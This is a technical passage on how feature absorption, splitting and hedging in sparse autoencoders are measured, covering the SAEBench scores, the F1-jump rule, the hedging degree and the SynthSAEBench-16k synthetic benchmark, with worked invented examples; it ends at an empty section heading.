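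Ablating every active latent on every missed token would be slow, so Chanin and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients. This method sums the gradient of $m$ along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. For letters with more than 200 missed tokens, they tested a random 200 and extrapolated.

They set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and reported the range over which they expected each one to work about equally well:

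| Threshold | Value used | Range expected to work |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 that makes an extra latent a main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | above 0, below 0.05 |
| Lead in ablation effect over the next latent | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

The similarity threshold is mainly a quick way to skip latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter. Most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, which matters for some later versions of the test. They also compared the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter instead of the average wrong letter. On layers 0 to 3, this hardly changed how the absorption rate varied across SAEs, and the version they adopted gave slightly lower values.

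### Late layers and partial absorption

The ablation requirement makes the rate convincing evidence that absorption affects the model, but it also limits the test to earlier layers. In Gemma-2-2B, attention moves the first-letter information from the token's own position to the position where the model will answer, at around layer 18. In later layers, changing a latent at the token's position has almost no effect on the answer, so the measured rate would fall towards zero even if the SAE had absorbed features.

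Chanin and colleagues therefore reported rates only for layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26 layers, although they believe absorption continues in later layers. The cutoff depends on the model and the task, so anyone using the rate with another model or task would need to find the new cutoff.

The rate also undercounts absorption within the layers it covers. It excludes tokens where the main latent still fires weakly, or where two latents absorb the feature and neither contributes clearly more than the other. The first case is the partial absorption seen in the toy model with varying magnitudes.

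Chanin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a conservative demonstration that absorption exists, but it is a bigger problem for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents, or both. An SAE design could therefore get a lower absorption rate by producing absorption in a form that the test does not detect.

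### The SAEBench absorption score

Chanin and colleagues had already outlined a fix in their appendix. It replaces ablation with each latent's contribution along the probe direction, allows several absorbing latents, and allows the main latents to fire weakly. SAEBench adopted all three changes and also scored absorption on each token as a fraction instead of a yes or no.

For a given token, let $R = x \cdot p$ be the projection of the residual stream $x$ onto the probe direction $p$. Let $M$ be the sum of the contributions $c_i$ from the main latents, and $A$ the sum from the absorbing latents. An absorbing latent must make a positive contribution and have a cosine similarity of at least $\tau_{ps}$ with the probe. If more than $A_{\max}$ latents qualify, only the $A_{\max}$ with the largest contributions count.

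The token receives a score if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents supply less than the full projection, $M < R$.
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share of it, $A/R \ge \tau_{pa}$.

The score is then

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A token that the probe classifies correctly scores 0 if it fails the second or third condition. Karvonen and colleagues define the overall score as the average over only the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

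Suppose a token has a residual projection of 10, of which the main latents supply 2 and the absorbing latents 6. The score is $6/(6+2) = 0.75$. The denominator is 8 because the score uses only the latents' contributions. The remaining 2 could be reconstruction error or part of the decoder bias, and it affects only whether the token meets the conditions.

The next table extends the example to six invented tokens:

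| Token | Probe correct? | $R$ | $M$ | $A$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sugar" | yes | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| " seven" | yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| " stone" | yes | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| " swift" | yes | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| " short" | yes | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| " szlachta" | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | left out |

The average over the five correctly probed tokens is $2/5 = 0.40$. The main latents fail to activate only on " short", so the 2024 rate would be at most $1/5 = 0.20$, and it would reach that only if one latent had the dominant ablation effect on that token.

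In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the absorption score, so that higher is better, as on their other evaluations. Their plots would show this SAE at 0.60. The inversion makes it easy to misread a number copied from one paper into another. It also makes large relative differences in absorption look small. A move from 0.90 to 0.95 on a SAEBench plot means absorption has halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

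Because the score is an average of fractions, it doesn't show how often a latent will fail to fire. Suppose one SAE scores 0.25 on every token, and another scores 1 on a quarter of its tokens and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.25, but the first SAE's main latent fires on every token, though more weakly than it should, while the second's doesn't fire on a quarter of them. Someone who wants to use the latent as a detector would much prefer the first SAE, and needs either the recall or a count of fully silent cases to tell the two apart. Chanin and colleagues similarly say of their own variants that including partial absorption gives a better picture of the overall level, but requiring silence is better for judging a classifier.

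### Settings that exclude almost nothing

The score depends on three settings, and the values that Karvonen and colleagues list in their table of parameters barely restrict it:

| Setting | Listed value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cosine similarity, $\tau_{ps}$ | $-1$ | Every latent passes, since no cosine similarity can be lower |
| Minimum share of the projection, $\tau_{pa}$ | 0 | Any total passes |
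| Maximum number of absorbing latents, $A_{\max}$ | the dictionary size | No limit |

With these values, every active latent other than the main ones counts as absorbing if its contribution is positive, however small. Unrelated latents can therefore be counted, because unrelated directions are almost never exactly orthogonal. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, positive or negative.

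Consider another invented token with a residual projection of 10. Its main latent works well and supplies 9. Another 80 latents fire at a strength of 5 each for reasons unrelated to the first letter. Half have a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the probe and half have $-0.02$, so each contributes 0.1 or $-0.1$. In the reconstruction these contributions cancel exactly. The score, however, adds up only the 40 positive ones:

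$$A = 40 \times 0.1 = 4, \qquad \frac{A}{A+M} = \frac{4}{4+9} \approx 0.31$$

The token meets all three conditions and scores 0.31, although no latent has absorbed anything.

This error should depend on L0. If 320 unrelated latents fire at half the strength, the sum of their squared activations is the same as before, but the positive contributions now total $160 \times 0.05 = 8$ and the score rises to 0.47. Real absorption should decrease as L0 rises, so small unrelated contributions would partly hide that trend or even reverse it. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, which suggests that such contributions don't dominate their published scores, though they may not be negligible.

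The second condition can add to the problem because it is a hard threshold. In the same example, the token scores 0 if the main latent supplies 10.1, but $4/13.9 \approx 0.29$ if it supplies 9.9. Main latents can fall just below the threshold for reasons unrelated to absorption. The L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE shrinks every activation, and the decoder bias may supply part of the projection in any SAE. With the listed settings, a ReLU SAE could get a worse score partly because of shrinkage.

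Some later papers cite stricter values, allowing at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1. These would correct the overcount that the listed settings produce in the example, removing all 80 unrelated latents and reducing the score to 0. But they can also undercount absorption by removing some real absorbers, since the typical range that Chanin and colleagues reported starts at about 0.05. The "short" latent, at 0.12, would only just qualify, and an equally strong absorber at 0.08 would add nothing to the score even on a token where it had completely replaced the main latent.

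### Which settings produced the published scores?

According to SAEBench's PyPI page, the default configuration files reproduce the paper's results, and the `stable_paper_version` branch pins every software dependency. But the configuration saved with SAEBench's absorption results doesn't show which values were used for the three settings that define an absorbing latent. It records the F1 threshold of 0.03 and the maximum of ten latents for the k-sparse probe, but omits those three settings.

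For each letter, SAEBench reports the mean absorption fraction, which is the score described above, and the full absorption rate, which is a share of tokens. If full absorption means what it did in 2024, with the main latents inactive and another latent active in their place, every fully absorbed token should have a score of 1 under the listed settings. The mean fraction could then never be lower than the full absorption rate.

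Results from April 2025 for two public Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B break this rule. For the SAE at layer 0, the letter P has a mean fraction of 0.214 but a full absorption rate of 0.246. For the SAE at layer 24, the mean fraction averages 0.211 across all letters and the full absorption rate averages 0.290. Either SAEBench defines full absorption more loosely than the 2024 paper did, or it computed the fractions with stricter settings than the table lists, which seems more likely. A similarity threshold of 0.1 for the fraction and a lower one for full absorption would produce this pattern, because some absorbing latents would count towards the full rate but not towards the fraction.

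This is only indirect evidence about two SAEs, and it doesn't establish which settings Karvonen and colleagues used for their plots. The settings behind a published absorption score are uncertain unless the publication states them. It is safer to run every SAE in a comparison through the same version of the code than to compare new scores with published ones.

In the layer-0 results, the overall fraction of 0.226 is the plain average of the 26 letter scores, so X, with 102 correctly probed tokens, counts as much as S, with 2,892. The paper describes averaging over tokens, which would give a similar value here, 0.234. The fraction varies widely between letters, with 0.01 for C and 0.84 for O, so a few badly absorbed letters can account for much of an SAE's overall score.

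### Does projection over-report absorption?

All of this evidence comes from the first-letter task. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a LessWrong post, notes that first letters are convenient because it is easy to train a probe when you already know where the feature should be active. Measuring absorption for other properties also requires reliable labels and an accurate probe.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) extended the test to other properties of tokens: the last letter, an initial capital, all capitals and common suffixes. Last letters behaved much like first letters, with absorption rising as L0 fell. The all-capitals and suffix tests had only 9 to 33 tokens each, too few to support a conclusion. His main result is that two ways of detecting absorption disagreed on capitalisation.

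The first used projection. It looked for a single latent, other than the main ones, that dominated the contributions along the probe direction. The second used ablation, as in 2024, to check whether the model relied on such a latent. Dvořák ran both on candidate tokens for absorption:

| Property | Projection | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial capital | 0.12 of candidates | 0 of 727 on Gemma-2-2B, 0 of 273 on Gemma-2-9B |
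| First letter | 0.53 of candidates | 0.045 on Gemma-2-9B |

The projection test still gave 0.03 when a random direction replaced the capitalisation probe. The 0.12 measured with the probe is above that baseline, but it comes from only 130 tokens, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.077 to 0.191 for the probe and 0.014 to 0.081 for the random direction).

Dvořák ruled out some simple explanations for the zeros. Gemma-2-9B identified capitalised tokens with 91% accuracy, so the model could do the task. The ablation test detected first-letter absorption at the same layer, so information hadn't yet moved away from the token. When he made the first-letter task harder, until the model's accuracy also fell to about 90%, ablation still found absorption at rates of about 0.017 to 0.035. He concludes that the projection method over-reports absorption for capitalisation, and suggests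 that the SAE spreads this feature over several latents.

The disagreement is weak evidence that the SAEBench score is too high, although it looks real. Dvořák describes his projection test as the current SAEBench standard, but it requires one dominant latent. The score that Karvonen and colleagues define is a fraction and allows any number of absorbing latents. We can't tell from his result what that score would be for capitalisation. With the settings in the paper's table, it could be higher than his 0.12, since it would also count small contributions from many latents.

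The ablation result of zero is also ambiguous. The 2024 test counts absorption only when one latent has a clearly larger effect than the others. If capitalisation is spread over several latents, the test could return zero even where the main latent is inactive and others have replaced it. The projection test is also unreliable for such features, because it may count accidental overlap as absorption.

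The term "over-reporting" also implies that absorption matters only when the model uses the absorbing latent. That is a reasonable standard for tracing a circuit. But for someone who wants a latent that detects capitalised words, a latent that does not fire on one has failed, whether or not the model would have used it.

Dvořák's post has a single author and was not peer reviewed. It covers only one well-sampled property beyond spelling and only one family of SAEs, and he acknowledges both of these limits. His random-direction baseline would still be a useful addition to SAEBench, whose score does not correct for accidental overlap.

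He also found that as he raised Gemma's accuracy on the first-letter task from 53% to 97%, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection rate stayed near 0.60. A weaker language model could therefore appear to have less absorption under the 2024 test simply because it is worse at spelling.

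## Measuring splitting

Both absorption measures depend on which latents count as main latents. Chanin and colleagues choose the main latents with a rule that is also the usual measure of splitting.

### The F1-jump rule

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues train $k$-sparse probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to 15. If increasing $k$ by one raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, the added latent counts as part of a split and becomes a main latent.

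Suppose the F1 scores for $k = 1, 2, 3$ are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.80. The second latent qualifies because it adds 0.09, but the third adds only 0.01, so the letter has two main latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) reports the number of latents per letter, so a letter that hasn't split scores 1.

The rule as stated doesn't cover every sequence of scores. With 0.70, 0.71 and 0.79, for example, the count depends on whether the search stops at the first small gain. A comparison should use the same convention throughout.

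A gain of 0.03 means different things for different letters. If no latent ever fires on a wrong token, precision is 1 and F1 depends only on recall $r$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

At a recall of 0.80, F1 is 0.889. Raising F1 by 0.03 takes a recall of 0.85, so the extra latent must catch another 5% of the letter's tokens. The SAEBench results for the layer-0 Matryoshka SAE include 2,892 S-tokens and 102 X-tokens, so 5% is about 145 tokens for S and about five for X. A latent for the word "short" could never catch 145 tokens, but one that fired on "xml", "XML" and "Xml", each with and without a leading space, would catch six. The same kind of single-word latent can therefore count as an absorber for S and as part of a split for X.

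The rule also can't detect a split once F1 reaches 0.97, because no latent can then add more than 0.03. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.97 corresponds to a recall of about 0.94, so the rule would miss a split if a letter's best latent caught 95% of its tokens, regardless of which latents fire on the other 5%.

### The letter L and the choice of threshold

A Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 105 has separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. The lowercase one (7112) fires even on fragments such as the "la" in the middle of "naplaćuje", and the uppercase one (7657) fires in text such as "LC" and "LIFT". A probe restricted to one of them misses most of the tokens that the other detects. Adding the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08, and each later one adds less than 0.01. For the letter N in the same SAE, each latent after the first adds less than 0.01, so N has a single main latent.

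Chanin and colleagues set the threshold by looking at cases like these, which they describe as typical. Recognisable splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, well above the gains from other latents. Their workable range of 0.01 to 0.05 lies between the two groups, and 0.03 is its midpoint. That threshold is reasonable for clear cases like L and N, but such cases don't show how often a gain falls inside the range, where the choice of threshold determines whether it counts as a split.

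The 0.03 rule can also give several main latents for a letter that the SAE has hardly captured. F1 scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, for example, would give three. *Tree SAE* keeps the rule but requires an F1 above 0.4 before treating a letter as represented. This seems sensible, but it can change which letters enter the average, so its counts aren't directly comparable with counts made without this threshold.

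### How the split count changes the absorption score

When a latent becomes a main latent, its contribution moves from $A$ to $M$ in the absorption score. For the invented token " swift", the main latents supplied 2 and the absorbing latents 6, which gave a score of 0.75. Suppose one absorbing latent supplied 5 of those 6. If it counted as part of a split under the F1 rule, $M$ would rise to 7, $A$ would fall to 1, and the score would drop to 0.125. Adding a main latent can also lower the 2024 rate but can't raise it, because that rate counts only tokens on which every main latent is inactive.

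The threshold can therefore turn absorption into splitting. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the SAE's latents divide them like this:

- The best S latent fires on 900 tokens.
- A second latent fires on 50 others, all written in capitals.
- Ten single-word latents cover the last 50, with five tokens each.

If no latent fires on a wrong token and whichever latent fires supplies the whole S direction, F1 is 0.947 with the best latent alone and 0.974 with the capitals latent added, a gain of 0.027. Each single-word latent would add less than 0.003.

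| Threshold | Main latents | Tokens counted as absorbed | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 50 | 0.05 |

Both thresholds are within the range that Chanin and colleagues consider workable. Lowering the threshold from one to the other halves the absorption score and doubles the split count for the same SAE. The lower threshold arguably describes this SAE better, because a latent for S-words in capitals is as easy to find and name as the one for uppercase L.

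Two SAEs can differ in the same way at a fixed threshold. In one, a single broad latent might cover everything the best latent misses, while in the other, dozens of narrow latents cover the same tokens. The first SAE would get a higher split count and a lower absorption score, even though its best latent detects the feature no better. A low absorption score is therefore more reassuring when the split count is close to 1. Reporting the best latent's recall, which is 0.90 in both rows of the table, also helps. This recall doesn't depend on the threshold, though it doesn't capture partial absorption.

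The rule can also miss splitting when a concept is divided among many latents. If twelve latents share a concept and each one after the first raises F1 by 0.02, the rule finds only one main latent, and the absorption score counts the other eleven as absorbers. This might happen with the name-position property in GPT-2 small, which an SAE spread over at least ten latents.

### Comparing SAEs of different widths

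The F1 rule counts latents within one SAE, but splitting is defined by comparing a narrow SAE with a wider one, so finding two main latents for L doesn't show that a narrower SAE would have had a single one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, make the comparison directly using a method they call *stitching*. They insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the latent duplicates something already there, and they replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE with it.

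Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by the highest cosine similarity between each latent's decoder column and any in the smaller SAE. For SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small, inserting a latent with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. They chose cutoffs of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after inspecting the data. According to Bussmann and colleagues, this work found that only about a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the width represent new concepts, while the rest cover much the same concepts more sparsely.

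Some of those remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combine concepts instead of dividing one. This *composition* is the same process as in the "red triangle" example. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination.

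If the nine combinations are equally common, each of the three "blue" latents covers a third of the blue objects. A probe for "blue" would have an F1 of 0.50, 0.80 and 1.00 at $k = 1$, 2 and 3, so the F1 rule would count three main latents. Given labels for "blue", the rule would correctly detect that "blue" is divided, but not that each latent also represents a shape.

### Meta-SAEs and decoder similarity

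One way to look for such combinations without labels is to train a *meta-SAE*, a second SAE whose data points are the decoder columns of the first. In the example, each of the nine columns is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, so six meta-latents could reconstruct them all. In a real SAE, Leask and colleagues found that a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Chanin and colleagues also mention "starts with E" as a component of such a latent, and absorption would leave this kind of component in a child latent's decoder column.

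Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder columns of SAEs. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the original SAE, with an average of four active per column. Their score was the share of variance in the decoder columns that the meta-SAE explained. A higher share suggests that the original latents have more components in common. At a width of 36,864, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for a BatchTopK SAE and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE.

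They also used a simpler measure, the average maximum similarity between decoder columns:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

This measure averages each latent's similarity to its closest neighbour over the whole dictionary. If the colour and shape directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the six-latent dictionary scores 0. The nine-latent dictionary scores 0.5, because the blue component makes up half the squared length of both "blue square" and "blue circle". The measure takes little compute and covers every latent, but it can't identify which component two latents share.

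Chance similarity also depends on the model and the dictionary width. The average maximum similarity would be roughly 0.09 for 65k random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and about 0.14 for 24k random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Similarity scores from different language models therefore need different baselines.

Neither measure is well suited to finding absorption. The S direction accounts for only $0.12^2$, or about 1.4%, of the squared length of the "short" latent's decoder column. A meta-SAE could omit that component with almost no increase in reconstruction error, although the model uses it to spell the word. Decoder columns also don't show whether the parent's latent still fires. Two columns may be similar only because the language model represents the concepts in similar directions.

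### Matching latents by when they fire

Activations can provide some information that decoder columns don't. Bussmann and colleagues used them to follow a concept across SAEs for a small language model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. They found such matches by comparing two latents' activations on the tokens where the more specific one fired.

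Firing together is weak evidence of a shared concept, though. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Another latent fired on about 20% of tokens with no apparent meaning, so it looked like a parent of many unrelated latents. *Tree SAE* proposes training a probe for the child's concept and requiring both latents' decoder columns to align with it. This removed the political latent from the "time" family, but it requires training a probe for every candidate child.

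### When splitting matters

A split like the one for L does little harm, and the resulting latents can be informative. Leask and colleagues cite an early example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three in a larger SAE. The new latents responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text, which the single latent did not separate.

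Splitting does more harm when the general latent disappears and the user needs the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a "punctuation mark" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the language model uses "punctuation mark" as a single concept, the dictionary no longer has a latent for it, and its direction remains only as a component of the specific latents. Someone tracing a circuit would then see several causes where the model has one, and someone trying to remove the concept would have to find every specific latent.

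An editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues gives some idea of how splitting affects practical use. They set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter, to see whether the model would change its answer. The edits worked better with 16k SAEs than with 65k ones, and the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Both splitting and absorption would produce this pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Karvonen and colleagues also offer splitting as a hypothesis for why most designs separate concepts less well at larger widths.

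Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several widths because the right level of detail depends on the task. A higher split count isn't necessarily a worse result, but a higher absorption score nearly always is.

### What 26 letters can show

The split count is most useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same model and layer, letter by letter, because the average alone can mislead. An average of 1.5 latents per letter means 13 extra latents across the alphabet, which could be one extra for each of 13 letters, or six for one letter and seven for another.

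The letters aren't independent tests either. Every letter has uppercase and lowercase forms, and most have tokens with and without a leading space. An SAE that separates tokens by case may split many letters at once, so the 26 counts may reflect only a few distinctions. The counts also involve very few latents. Even three main latents per letter would total 78, less than 0.5% of a 16k dictionary. An SAE could keep one latent for each letter, giving a perfect split count of 1, and still have no general latent for punctuation.

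## Measuring hedging, and testing on synthetic data with known features

A hedged latent can score well on both the absorption and splitting metrics because the first-letter task measures whether the main latents fire and how much of the probe direction they supply, but not what else they add to the reconstruction.

The single latent in the toy SAE contains about 0.24 units of the child ("short") for each unit of the parent ("starts with S"). It supplies about 0.95 of the S projection on an ordinary S-word and about 1.17 on "short". No other latent exists to take over, so the 2024 absorption rate and the SAEBench absorption score are both 0. In an SAE with thousands of latents, the 5% shortfall on ordinary S-words could raise the SAEBench score slightly by making those tokens eligible for scoring, but nobody could recognise that increase as hedging.

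If two features are only loosely correlated, a hedged latent may also fire on tokens that contain only the other feature, which lowers its F1. But many other faults also lower F1.

In a post that preceded the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues tried to remove hedging by changing the loss. Since squaring the error causes hedging, they switched from the squared length of the error to the length itself partway through training, a method they call *snap loss*. It removed the hedging in small toy models. They then trained SAEs with 32k latents on a language model, using five seeds and four L0 values, and found no clear difference in SAEBench results between the two losses. They concluded that hedging in real models is either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice, but they couldn't tell which because they had no score for hedging.

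### The hedging degree

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measure hedging by adding latents to an SAE. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should pull the part back out. The existing latent's decoder column should then move along the new latent's direction. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents.
2. Make a copy and add $N$ new latents to it, starting in random directions.
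3. Continue training both the original and the copy on the same tokens, so that any difference between them comes from the new latents.
4. Scale every decoder column to length 1. For each of the $L$ original latents, subtract its column in the original SAE from its column in the copy, and call the difference $\Delta_i$.
5. Find the length of $\Delta_i$ within the space spanned by the new latents' decoder columns, and subtract its length within the space spanned by $N$ random directions.
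6. Average the result over the $L$ original latents.

The result is the *hedging degree*:

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\Delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\Delta_i\rVert\Big), \qquad P = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

The columns of $W$ are the $N$ new decoder columns for $P_{\text{new}}$ and the $N$ random directions for $P_{\text{rand}}$. The measure uses only the decoder because absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder column.

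For most of their experiments, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained L1 and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens of the Pile, then added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. The widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 and the L0 from about 5 to 200. No SAE reached a hedging degree of 0, even at the largest width. Very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in the BatchTopK SAEs, but width had a much larger effect.

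They also added a single latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The existing latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction, number 3094, fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link style sheets, among other things. Hedging should affect this kind of parent-child pair, so the measure seems to pick up real relationships.

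### Reading a hedging degree

A high $h$ means that, on average, the existing latents moved more along directions that the new latents now cover than along random directions. It isn't a percentage, so a value of 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of the latents are hedged.

The hedging degree $h$ depends on the number of new latents, $N$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random change has about a sixth of its length inside the space spanned by 64 random directions, and the second term subtracts this amount. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that $h$ increased with $N$ up to about 250. With 2,304 new latents, both projections would normally cover the whole space, and $h$ would be 0 regardless of the amount of hedging. Hedging degrees are therefore comparable only for the same $N$ and the same number of dimensions.

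Absorption can lower $h$ even when the old latent loses the same amount of the child. Suppose a new latent is added to the toy SAE and the hedged latent's decoder column returns to the pure parent direction. In the toy model's 50 dimensions, $h$ is about 0.21 if the new latent points along the child alone, but about 0.12 if it absorbs the parent and points along the sum of parent and child.

Some of the decrease in $h$ with width could also come from averaging over more latents. Adding 64 latents increases a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new feature is closely related to only a few existing latents, $h$ will be smaller for a wider dictionary even when those few are just as hedged.

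Several things other than hedging could raise $h$:

- **Splitting.** If one latent covers both uppercase and lowercase L and a new latent takes over the uppercase tokens, the old latent's column will move away from the uppercase direction. The hedging degree counts this movement, whether or not the original latent was a mistake.
- **Uneven activations.** Language-model activations vary much more along some directions than others. Any further learning probably happens mostly along the high-variance directions, which the new latents are also likely to favour. Random directions are a weak baseline for this.
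- **Training settings.** BatchTopK SAEs had higher hedging degrees than L1 SAEs, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the L1 penalty discourages some mixing. But they also used a learning rate about four times higher for the BatchTopK SAEs, which could move the decoder columns further. The default L0 differed too, at 25 for BatchTopK and around 50 for L1.

The measure also takes a lot of compute, since it requires two more training runs for every SAE. It can only detect hedging of features that the new latents happen to learn.

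### Telling hedging from absorption in the weights

In a toy model, the weights alone can distinguish the two failures. The next table gives the cosine similarity of each latent's encoder row and decoder column with each true feature. The values come from the bias-free solutions for the parent and child described earlier, so a trained SAE may not match them exactly.

| Latent | Encoder, parent | Encoder, child | Decoder, parent | Decoder, child |
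|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful parent latent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedged parent latent | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Parent latent, full absorption | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Child latent, full absorption | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The parent latent's decoder column is the easiest place to start. If it has a positive child component, the latent is hedged. If it has no child component but the encoder has a negative one, the child's latent has absorbed the parent. A negative child component in both the encoder and decoder means hedging with a negatively correlated feature, which is easy to mistake for absorption if you look only at the encoder.

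A parent's encoder can look clean even when hedging and absorption are both present, because hedging adds a positive child component to it and absorption adds a negative one, and the two can cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed this by tuning a Matryoshka SAE on toy data.

Zhang and colleagues relied on the similarity between encoder and decoder to rule out hedging, and they define a hedge score as 1 minus the absolute value of that similarity. The hedged latent in the table would score 0, the same as a faithful one, while both latents in the absorbed pair would score 0.29. The score is closer to a test for absorption, though encoders and decoders can also differ because features overlap. The reported values also seem to contain an error, since the median similarity of 0.94 implies a median hedge score of about 0.06, but they report 0.014.

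In a language model, probe directions must stand in for the true features. A probe that separates "short" from all other tokens is likely to include some of the "starts with S" direction, since every occurrence of "short" contains it. Training the probe to separate "short" from other S-words should give a cleaner direction for "short". Even so, a small similarity may reflect how the model arranges its features rather than a fault in the SAE.

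### SynthSAEBench-16k

Synthetic data needs no probes because the experimenter chooses the features. Many earlier toy models had fewer than ten features, and researchers usually built a new model for each paper. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger, standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space.

Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root with four children, and branches by four again at the next two levels, which gives $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features per tree. The other 5,504 features are outside the trees. The process for generating one activation vector is roughly this:

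1. Draw the features that are present. Their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare, and range from 40% down to 0.05%. Weak random correlations make some features more likely to occur together.
2. Remove every feature whose parent is absent. If several children of the same parent are present, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a magnitude, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. A child's magnitude also scales with its parent's.
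4. Multiply each feature's direction by its magnitude, add the results together, and add a small constant vector.

Each vector contains 34 features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the initial frequencies so that removing features in the second step has little effect on the final frequencies.

They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect every SAE trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE this narrow will almost inevitably show some hedging, which they consider part of the problem SAE designers need to solve rather than a confound. Training one SAE on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, so repeating a run with several seeds is practical.

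### Matched decoder similarity and firing F1

The benchmark has two main scores. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures whether the decoder columns point in the right directions. Despite its name, it is an average of cosine similarities. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With decoder columns $d_j$ and true directions $t_i$, all of length 1, the score is

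$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot t_i|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ now stands for the number of features.

The *firing F1* measures whether latents fire at the right times. Each latent's match is the feature whose direction is most similar to the latent's decoder column, and the score is the latent's F1 as a detector of that feature, averaged over all latents. Two latents can match the same feature, which lowers a separate *uniqueness* score.

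The parent and child from the toy model illustrate both scores. Under full absorption, the parent's latent has a similarity of 1 with the parent, and the child's latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the child, so the MCC is $(1 + 0.71)/2 \approx 0.85$. The parent's latent does not fire on the fifth of the parent's occurrences that include the child, so its F1 is 0.89.

The child's latent is equally similar to the parent and the child, so its F1 depends on how the tie is broken. Its F1 is 1 if it is matched to the child, but 0.33 if it is matched to the parent, where its recall is only 0.2.

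| SAE | MCC | Firing F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, two latents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full absorption, child's latent scored on the child | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Full absorption, child's latent scored on the parent | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Hedging, one latent | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The tie matters for SynthSAEBench-16k because its common features have slightly larger magnitudes than its rare ones. A child latent that has fully absorbed its parent could therefore point slightly closer to the parent, and its F1 would then be much lower. The hedged latent has a perfect F1 because it fires on exactly the right inputs, so its wrong direction shows up only in the MCC.

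### Results by architecture

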